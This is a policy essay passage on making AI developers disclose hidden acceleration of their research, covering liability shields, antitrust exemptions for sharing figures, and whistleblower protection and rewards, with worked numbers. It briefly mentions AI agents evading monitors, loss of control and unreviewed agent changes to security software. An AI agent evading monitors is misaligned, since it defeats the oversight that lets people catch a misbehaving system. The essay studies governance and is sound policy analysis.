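If a company has a secret worth $10 billion, faces a 10 percent chance of detection and could keep 80 percent of the secret's value by reporting confidentially, staying silent is worth $1 billion more than reporting, before counting any sanctions. A liability shield worth $200 million would be too small to change that. A company that put its chance of causing the disaster at 5 percent would value the shield at $1 billion, just enough to make it report. The offer would therefore appeal most to the companies that thought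 themselves most dangerous. If the secret were worth $100 billion, the difference would be $10 billion, and even the company with a 5 percent chance would stay silent.

Shields can also discourage safety work. Suppose $50 million of extra testing would cut the chance of the $20 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The testing is worth paying for if the company is liable, because it saves $100 million in expected damages. A company with a shield saves nothing in damages and might skip the testing. The exclusion for recklessness helps only partly, because a company that never ran the test may be able to say it did not know about the danger.

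Supporters reply that developers would still face many claims. Lummis said that her bill did not create "blanket immunity" and that professionals would keep their own duty to check an AI system's output, according to her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025). According to the bill's findings, uncertainty about liability slows the responsible use of AI, and professionals need to know a tool's limits to judge when to rely on it. Ball's answer is stronger because his certifying bodies would check that developers had met a higher standard before they got any protection. Liability also deters less than it appears to when a disaster would cost far more than the company could pay.

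Another objection is that a company could earn its shield with a document that contains little information. SB 3444 requires only a "high-level summary" of the company's testing procedures and thresholds. The company could redact proprietary information without giving reasons, and the bill assigns no official to check the redactions. False information in the certificate that goes with a federal agreement would violate the bill but carry no penalty under it.

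The RISE Act has better rules on redaction, but it requires model cards to be only as rigorous as those of other companies in the industry, so thin cards would be enough if every developer published them. A duty to disclose acceleration would need a firmer standard. Otherwise, a company could write that AI "contributes substantially" to its research and keep its immunity.

SB 3444 might also have rewarded developers for things they were already doing. A developer that complied with another state's "substantially similar" framework would have counted as complying with the Illinois bill, and California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. If a court found California's law similar enough, those developers could have gained immunity for billion-dollar disasters without disclosing anything new. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty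 liability* reports that critics called the bill unusually permissive.

The bill's supporters could fairly answer that its federal route involves more than publishing documents, because government researchers would get access to the models. The agreement must let the agency release information about evaluations of publicly released models, but not of internal ones. An agency could therefore learn about an internal model without rivals learning about it too. But access to a model would not show how much computing the company's research agents used or how quickly its research was moving.

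Legislators have been reluctant to offer AI developers conditional immunity. The RISE Act had no cosponsors and no recorded action after its introduction, according to the American Institute of Physics bill tracker *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025). The Illinois Senate sent that state's bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Illinois later required annual audits of large developers under a different law. The federal FRONTIER Act would also require review by independent verification organizations, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Governments have less reason to offer immunity in exchange for audits that they can require.

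A shield to encourage companies to report acceleration could be much narrower. It could keep the report out of lawsuits, as the EU does with leniency statements, and leave the company liable for any harm its models caused. Even a company with a broader shield would benefit from this protection. If it reported that its research had tripled in speed while its safeguards stayed the same, a plaintiff could use the report to help prove recklessness, and the company could lose its immunity. A company that expected this would have a reason to leave that information out.

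### Sharing figures with competitors

Antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, and an exchange of sensitive business information can be evidence of such an agreement. Figures on a developer's pace are sensitive because they show what it may be able to sell and how soon. Suppose three developers each plan to spend $6 billion on a training run because each suspects the others are close to a breakthrough. They compare figures and learn that none is working more than 1.3 times as fast as before. Each might then postpone its run for six months, which would save all three money but make their customers wait longer for better systems.

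Even if the developers never discussed slowing down, an antitrust authority could suspect that the exchange was meant to cause a delay. Some people would welcome the delay for safety reasons, but courts would still have to decide whether safety justified the loss of competition.

In a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share antitrust enforcement, considered properly designed exchanges of technical threat information unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The statement distinguished such information from prices, output, costs and business plans. AI developers could make a similar case for sharing a model's vulnerabilities or how an agent evaded a monitor. The case would be harder to make for model capabilities, release dates, training investment and the pace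 of innovation, which are much closer to business plans.

A company that sends its figures only to the government avoids most of this risk because it has made no agreement with a competitor, so developers don't need an antitrust exemption to file confidential reports. The risk returns if officials pass the figures on. Outside evaluators could cause the same problem if they worked inside several developers and told one how fast another was moving. Ball suggests sharing safety research through a government or private intermediary, which would have to keep each company's pace confidential. The industry is so small that even an average could reveal a company's pace.

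Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked in September for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies worried a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. OpenAI disputed the need for one. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks without a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

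Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a limited antitrust exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* cites a Bloomberg report that lawmakers had added the proposal to the annual defense bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, also reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. Congress had not finished the bill by early November, so companies could not yet rely on the exemption.

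The Banks–Schiff exemption might or might not cover acceleration. A developer could argue that faster research leaves people less time to catch a misbehaving system, so figures on the pace of research are information about loss of control. If courts accepted this argument, companies could use the exemption to share almost any research plan, but if courts rejected it, companies that had shared the figures could face lawsuits. Congress would need to state which figures the exemption covers and who can see them.

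*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had already said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests, which he thought would protect established companies from new competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request a ruse.

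Former officials also doubted that an exemption was necessary. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under the previous administration, argued that antitrust law doesn't prohibit genuine cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, said that any leading AI laboratory with a concern would get a meeting. By late September, the department was considering new guidance on AI safety. Companies can also describe a planned collaboration through the department's business-review process, and the department will tell them whether it currently intends to challenge the plan.

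Guidance gives companies less protection than an exemption, because it describes only how the agencies intend to enforce the law. Courts may find it persuasive, but states and private plaintiffs can still sue. Only Congress can create a new exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) records a continuing debate in mid-November over whether existing law was enough.

Developers with legal permission to exchange figures could still report false ones. A leading developer might understate its speed so that its rivals would relax, or exaggerate it to persuade them that they could not catch up. A company with a large secret lead might refuse to take part.

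Congress could offer the exemption in return for reporting to the government. For example, it could protect talks about a joint safety measure only if every participant had confidentially filed its pace figures with an authority that could audit them and penalize false ones. The participants could then discuss the measure without seeing each other's figures. The authority would also have to let smaller developers join on the same terms, or Ferguson's objection would apply. The exemption would give companies that wanted to cooperate a reason to report accurately, but it would offer nothing to a company that wanted to race.

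## Protection, leniency and rewards for individual insiders

A company that wants to win a race can turn down every offer described so far, but it can't hide its pace unless the people who work on its research keep quiet. They know how fast the work is going, and they receive only a small share of the gains from secrecy. But an insider who speaks up bears most of the resulting harm, while the benefit goes mainly to the public.

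### What an insider risks

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. The Institute for Law & AI credits the dispute over OpenAI's exit paperwork with helping to persuade lawmakers that AI staff needed new protections.

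An insider can also lose a job without being able to prove why. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company denied any connection and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and her former colleagues may conclude that objecting is dangerous even if OpenAI is telling the truth.

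Insiders face further legal risks. A figure for a company's research speedup may be a trade secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If the government classified the project, telling the public about it could be a crime.

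| What the insider risks | What can offset it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal or demotion | Anti-retaliation law | The insider may have to fight a long case, and other laboratories may not want to hire a known whistleblower |
| Loss of equity, or a lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement | A ban on enforcing such agreements against people who report; a reward | Few rewards apply to AI acceleration |
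| A trade-secret claim | Immunity for confidential reports to officials | The immunity may not apply if nobody broke the law |
| Prosecution for taking part | Individual leniency | The insider may still lose the job |
| Prosecution for revealing classified information | Reporting to officials cleared to receive it | Those officials may already know and approve |

### Laws against retaliation

Anti-retaliation laws forbid employers to punish people for protected reports and let those who are punished seek a remedy. Sayidali and colleagues note that no single federal law protects whistleblowers in private companies, and that most state laws, apart from New York's, protect only reports of legal violations. Those state laws would often not protect an employee who revealed that AI had tripled her company's pace, because she would have reported nothing illegal.

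California's SB 53 protects AI staff who report risks, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A covered employee may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who runs automated experiments may not be covered. A safety employee who reported a threefold speedup would have to connect it to a danger that meets SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophic risk.

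The EU's Whistleblower Directive requires companies with 50 or more employees in member states to set up secure internal reporting channels and protect people who use them (Krotoski and Sidhu, 2025, *How to Adjust Internal Reporting for the DOJ Antitrust Whistleblower Era*). The AI Act applies the directive to reports of its own violations. Insiders may go straight to the authorities, and the directive protects them even if they reasonably but wrongly believed that the law covered what they reported. That protection matters for reports about internal models, because lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers those models.

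In the United States, the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect more people and more kinds of report than SB 53. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They could report legal violations, security weaknesses that might let foreign entities acquire AI technology, or a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. Courts have not read that phrase as requiring a catastrophe. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that the bill is better than SB 53 because its coverage is wider, and that it still safeguards employers' legitimate interests.

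Even under this bill, reporting only that research was going three times as fast might not qualify. An employee would have a much stronger case if she also reported that the company had stopped reviewing its agents' changes to security software, because she could then point to a specific danger.

Under the bill, someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor and could take the case to a federal court and jury after 180 days, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Employers could not use arbitration clauses signed in advance to keep the dispute out of court. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, approves of this and of the protection for people who raise concerns with their own supervisors, but wants Congress to strengthen the bill (*AWPA Suggested Amendments*, 2026).

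Congress had not passed the bill by early November 2026, and the bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. In late September, Grassley tried to get the bill through the Senate by unanimous consent. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the incoming Democratic majorities are eager to investigate technology companies, but that it's unclear what form their work on AI will take.

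The original draft of another House package, the Great American AI Act, included its own whistleblower protections. Saxena reports that the package would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. If Congress overrode the state laws and dropped the whistleblower provisions, California's AI staff could have less protection than they do now.

### Leniency for people who took part

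Anti-retaliation laws don't protect insiders from prosecution. Suppose an engineer follows orders to record research jobs as "evaluation", and the company uses those records in a false report to the authority. If he reports the company, he also reveals his own role. In cartel cases, the Justice Department's Individual Leniency Policy protects people from prosecution if they disclose their own part in a cartel and meet the policy's conditions.

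Few people use individual leniency. *Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime* (Angelucci and Han, 2015) suggests one reason. Corporate leniency also covers a company's employees, so a manager who wants to keep his job would rather persuade the company to apply than apply alone and expose it to sanctions.

Angelucci and Han's economic model shows how forgiving employees who confess can reduce misconduct. In the model, an employee can gain by breaking a rule, such as by skipping a slow safety procedure, but this makes an accident more likely. The authority audits some of the companies that have accidents and fines both employee and employer if it finds misconduct. The employer can either tolerate misconduct or prevent it by paying a bonus when no accident happens.

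Suppose breaking the rule raises the chance of an accident from 20 to 80 percent. The authority audits half of the companies that have accidents and detects misconduct in half of the guilty companies it audits, so a guilty employee who stays silent has a 20 percent chance of conviction. The fines are $500,000 for the employee and $5 million for the company, so the employee's expected loss is $100,000 and the company's is $1 million.

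Now the authority offers full amnesty to employees who confess. A company that tolerates misconduct can keep the employee quiet only by promising to pay his fine, which costs it another $100,000 on average. If it lets him confess instead, the authority can charge it $1.1 million, because keeping him quiet would cost the company just as much. Either way, the amnesty makes tolerating misconduct $100,000 more expensive.

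The amnesty also makes misconduct more tempting to the employee, but this matters little if the employer already pays a large bonus. Suppose an employee could gain $1.15 million by breaking the rule, and the company offers him $1.75 million if there is no accident. He expects $1.4 million if he obeys, but gets $1.15 million if he breaks the rule and confesses, because he forfeits the bonus. If an accident costs the company $500,000 before any fine, the company will be willing to pay to prevent misconduct by employees who could gain up to $1.15 million with the amnesty, compared with $1.075 million without it.

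Angelucci and Han find that when employees are indifferent to risk, it is best to forgive the confessing employee completely and reduce the employer's penalty only partly. The authority also saves on audits, as in Kaplow and Shavell's model.

When the employer monitors its staff and reports one of them, the best policy is again to give the employer a partial reduction, to $1 million in this example, but to make the employee pay the full $500,000. Employers that want to prevent misconduct can then credibly threaten to turn in offenders, while employees of companies that tolerate it can turn themselves in. US antitrust policy, by contrast, normally protects employees who cooperate when their company reports first. Angelucci and Han cite the defense that this encourages employees to tell their superiors, so that the whole company can apply for leniency together.

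An AI authority could use both schemes against a research director who hid a speedup from the company's own safety board. It would spare junior staff who confessed to helping but punish a director whom the company turned in. However, Angelucci and Han assume that misconduct hurts the employer, and they leave cases where the employer benefits to future research. Hidden acceleration will usually benefit the company, and its leaders may have ordered the concealment.

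Giving insiders a better alternative probably still raises the price of their silence. Equity that employees lose if they speak already works much like the payments for silence in the model. In the model, forbidding a company to cover its employees' fines doesn't help, because the company can compensate them through ordinary wages instead. Similarly, an AI developer banned from using non-disparagement agreements could still give generous stock grants to the people who know the most.

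### Paying people to report

A whistleblower reward is a payment, usually a share of the penalty, to someone whose information leads to a successful enforcement action. It can leave an insider better off than he was before he took part in the violation, whereas amnesty can at best return him to that position.

The Antitrust Division started a reward program in July 2025 with the US Postal Service, which could already pay for information about violations of postal law. The tip must be voluntary and original, and lead to penalties of at least $1 million. People who took part in the offense can qualify, with the same exceptions for coercers and leaders as in corporate leniency. They can first contact the authorities anonymously through a lawyer. The first reward, in January 2026, was $1 million for information that led to bid-rigging charges in online used-vehicle auctions, according to *Old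 Crime, New Code*, a 2026 speech by Glad, the Division's acting head of criminal enforcement.

The table compares this program with two older American ones and a British one. The results come from Krotoski and Sidhu, except for the January reward. The SEC regulates US securities markets, and the CFTC regulates US futures markets.

| Program | Reward | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | 10 to 30 percent of penalties, if they exceed $1 million | More than $2.2 billion to 444 people from 2011 to fiscal year 2024 |
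| CFTC | 10 to 30 percent of penalties, if they exceed $1 million | About $390 million from 2014 to 2024, in cases with nearly $3.2 billion in sanctions |
| Antitrust Division and Postal Service | 15 to 30 percent of fines, if they are at least $1 million | First reward, $1 million, in January 2026 |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority | Up to £250,000 | Not given |

The SEC has paid whistleblowers an average of about $5 million each, though one award of $279 million in 2023 made up about an eighth of the total paid. A separate program in the Justice Department's Criminal Division drew more than 250 tips in its first few months, many about conduct previously unknown to the government. These figures suggest rewards bring in information, but they don't measure how many insiders stayed silent despite the rewards.

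Most of these programs pay only if someone has broken the law and the government collects a penalty. If a developer lied to investors about its pace, an employee might have a claim under the SEC program. If the developer said nothing and had no duty to report, there would be no penalty to share.

Existing penalties are also too small to support useful rewards. Thirty percent of California's $1 million maximum fine is $300,000, less than a sixth of the equity Kokotajlo stood to lose. An insider who is sure to lose $2 million by speaking and sees a one-in-five chance that the report will lead to a penalty would need a $10 million reward to break even on average. At 30 percent, that reward would require a penalty of about $33 million. Fines under the EU AI Act could be large enough, but the Act offers no rewards.

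A legislature could instead pay fixed amounts for verified information about a company's pace, whether or not the company had broken a rule. Five useful reports a year at $10 million each would cost $50 million, which is very little compared with a secret worth $10 billion. An authority would have to decide in advance what counts as useful, or it would pay for news that the company was about to publish.

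The AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers no rewards. In March 2026, researchers proposed a program that would pay AI whistleblowers a share of the sanction, similar to the 10 to 30 percent that the SEC and CFTC pay. Financial incentives played a part in 27 percent of the past whistleblowing cases the researchers studied, even though rewards were rarely available. Money would not have covered every risk, since four of the whistleblowers received death threats.

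### How insiders change the company's calculation

In the basic calculation, the chance of detection rises with the number of insiders. If n people know the secret and each independently has a chance q of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With 50 people and a 2 percent chance each, that is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent.

The table uses the earlier example of a $10 billion secret that reporting or detection would destroy completely, with full forgiveness for a company that reports. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the smallest sufficient sanction was $90 billion. In the table, insiders are the only source of detection, and the authority confirms every true report.

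| Informed insiders (n) | Chance that each reports (q) | Chance that at least one reports | Smallest sufficient sanction for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 percent | 98 percent | $0.2 billion |
| 50 | 2 percent | 64 percent | $5.7 billion |
| 10 | 2 percent | 18 percent | $45 billion |
| 3 | 2 percent | 6 percent | $160 billion |
| 10 | 10 percent | 65 percent | $5.4 billion |

Automating research reduces n. If agents do the work of 40 of the 50 people, the required sanction rises from $5.7 billion to $45 billion, which may be more than the company can pay. The people who remain will probably be senior staff with the most equity to lose, so q may fall too. The law could respond by protecting and rewarding insiders who report. If that raises each insider's chance of reporting from 2 to 10 percent, as in the last row, ten people are as much of a threat to the company as fifty were before.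 The law could also make more people answerable, for example by requiring named executives and research leads to sign each quarterly report, with penalties for knowingly signing a false one.

The formula assumes that insiders decide independently, which they don't. Colleagues share a culture, managers and often fears. Suppose a company is equally likely to have a culture so fearful that nobody will report or one open enough that each person has a 4 percent chance of reporting. Each person's average chance is still 2 percent, but with 50 insiders the chance of a report falls from 64 to about 44 percent, and the required sanction rises to $13 billion. People may also stay quiet because they expect someone else to speak, but one person's report may encourage others to confirm it.

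A report also has to convince the authority. If the authority confirms only half of the true reports it receives, the chance of detection with 50 independent insiders falls to 32 percent and the required sanction rises to about $21 billion. An insider who brings job logs or internal messages is far more likely to be believed than one who only says that an intelligence explosion has begun.

Rewards for insiders also recreate part of the race to confess, which a company with no accomplices would otherwise not face. Glad describes a "second race" in antitrust cases, between insider and company, in which a company can lose its chance of leniency while its lawyers are scheduling their next meeting. He adds that many more people can see a collusive algorithm than a traditional cartel, including the engineers who built the algorithm and the data scientists who chose its training inputs. Many people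 can likewise see what happens in AI research, as long as people still do much of it.

A company that delays reporting risks having an insider report first. If the 64 percent in the table is the chance of an insider report within a year, and the rate is constant, a company that takes three months to decide runs a 22 percent risk of this. That risk puts pressure on the company only if it is worse off reporting second, so the law would have to reduce or remove leniency once an insider had reported.

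Companies and governments may also make it harder for insiders to speak. A bill that Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in September 2026 would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers report how they vet staff and guard against insider threats, and recertify the information at least every 90 days (The Vanguard USA, *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*, 2026). The bill is aimed at espionage and theft, but records of who opened which file could also help a company identify a whistleblower. It would also require suppliers to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours of any development that presents an acute national security risk, which might include a sudden acceleration. The Senate has so far only referred the bill to a committee.

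### Objections to rewarding insiders

Insiders can be honestly mistaken about how much AI is accelerating development. Anthropic employees estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR estimated the company's speedup at about twofold. If 1 percent of a developer's 3,000 employees reported similar impressions each year, an authority would get 30 false alarms a year from that company alone, so it would need staff who could check claims against computing records. Laws usually protect employees who reasonably believed what they reported, even if they were mistaken. That standard is worth keeping, because people who must be certain before they speak will wait too long. Rewards can have a stricter standard and go only to people whose information the authority confirms.

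Companies also worry that insiders will leak their methods to rivals. A law can address most of this worry by protecting only confidential reports to designated recipients, such as a regulator, a congressional committee or the insider's own lawyer. The insider usually needs to reveal only how fast the research is going and what the company told the authority, not the company's methods. But a designated recipient may ignore the report or may be working with the company. The EU directive therefore protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act within a set time, normally three months, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. Without such an exception, an AI law would leave insiders no lawful way to warn the public if the government were helping to keep the secret.

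Krotoski and Sidhu, who advise companies, warn that rewards draw employees away from internal channels, where the company might have fixed the problem sooner. But in a 2024 survey by the accounting firm EY, more than half of employees doubted that their company would address misconduct they reported internally, and nearly half feared retaliation. Some insiders go to the authorities only after reporting internally. In one case from 2024, a company paid $42.5 million to settle kickback allegations after a compliance officer, frustrated by its inaction, reported her concerns outside the company.

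An internal-first window can reduce the conflict. Under SEC rules, an employee who reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days is treated as having reported on the earlier date, so the employee doesn't lose priority by going to the company first. The Justice Department's 120-day limit for companies that receive an internal complaint applies even if the whistleblower has already gone to the government. For AI, 120 days is probably too long. A company working at twice its old pace would make eight months of progress in that time, and it could also use the delay to identify the employee and alter records. Thirty days might be enough, with an exception for insiders who have reason to think senior managers are involved.

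Rewards can also tempt insiders to delay reporting. Suppose the penalty for hidden acceleration grows by $10 million a month and the reward is 20 percent of that penalty. An insider who reports after one month gets $2 million, and one who reports after six months gets $12 million. The Antitrust Division considers how promptly a person reported when it sets a reward, and an AI authority could reduce payments for each month of unexplained delay. The risk that a colleague will report first also discourages waiting, though much less at a company where only three people know about the acceleration.

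Harm to candid discussion may be the hardest problem to avoid. Researchers who expect a colleague to pass their messages to a regulator may stop writing down how much AI is speeding up their work, and the company would then understand its own pace less well. A law that never penalized honest estimates would reduce this problem, and it could also forbid companies to punish staff for recording them. A company could still confine the figures to a few people. Teams that didn't know what others had found would then repeat failed experiments and miss useful results, but this will matter less as agents take over the work.
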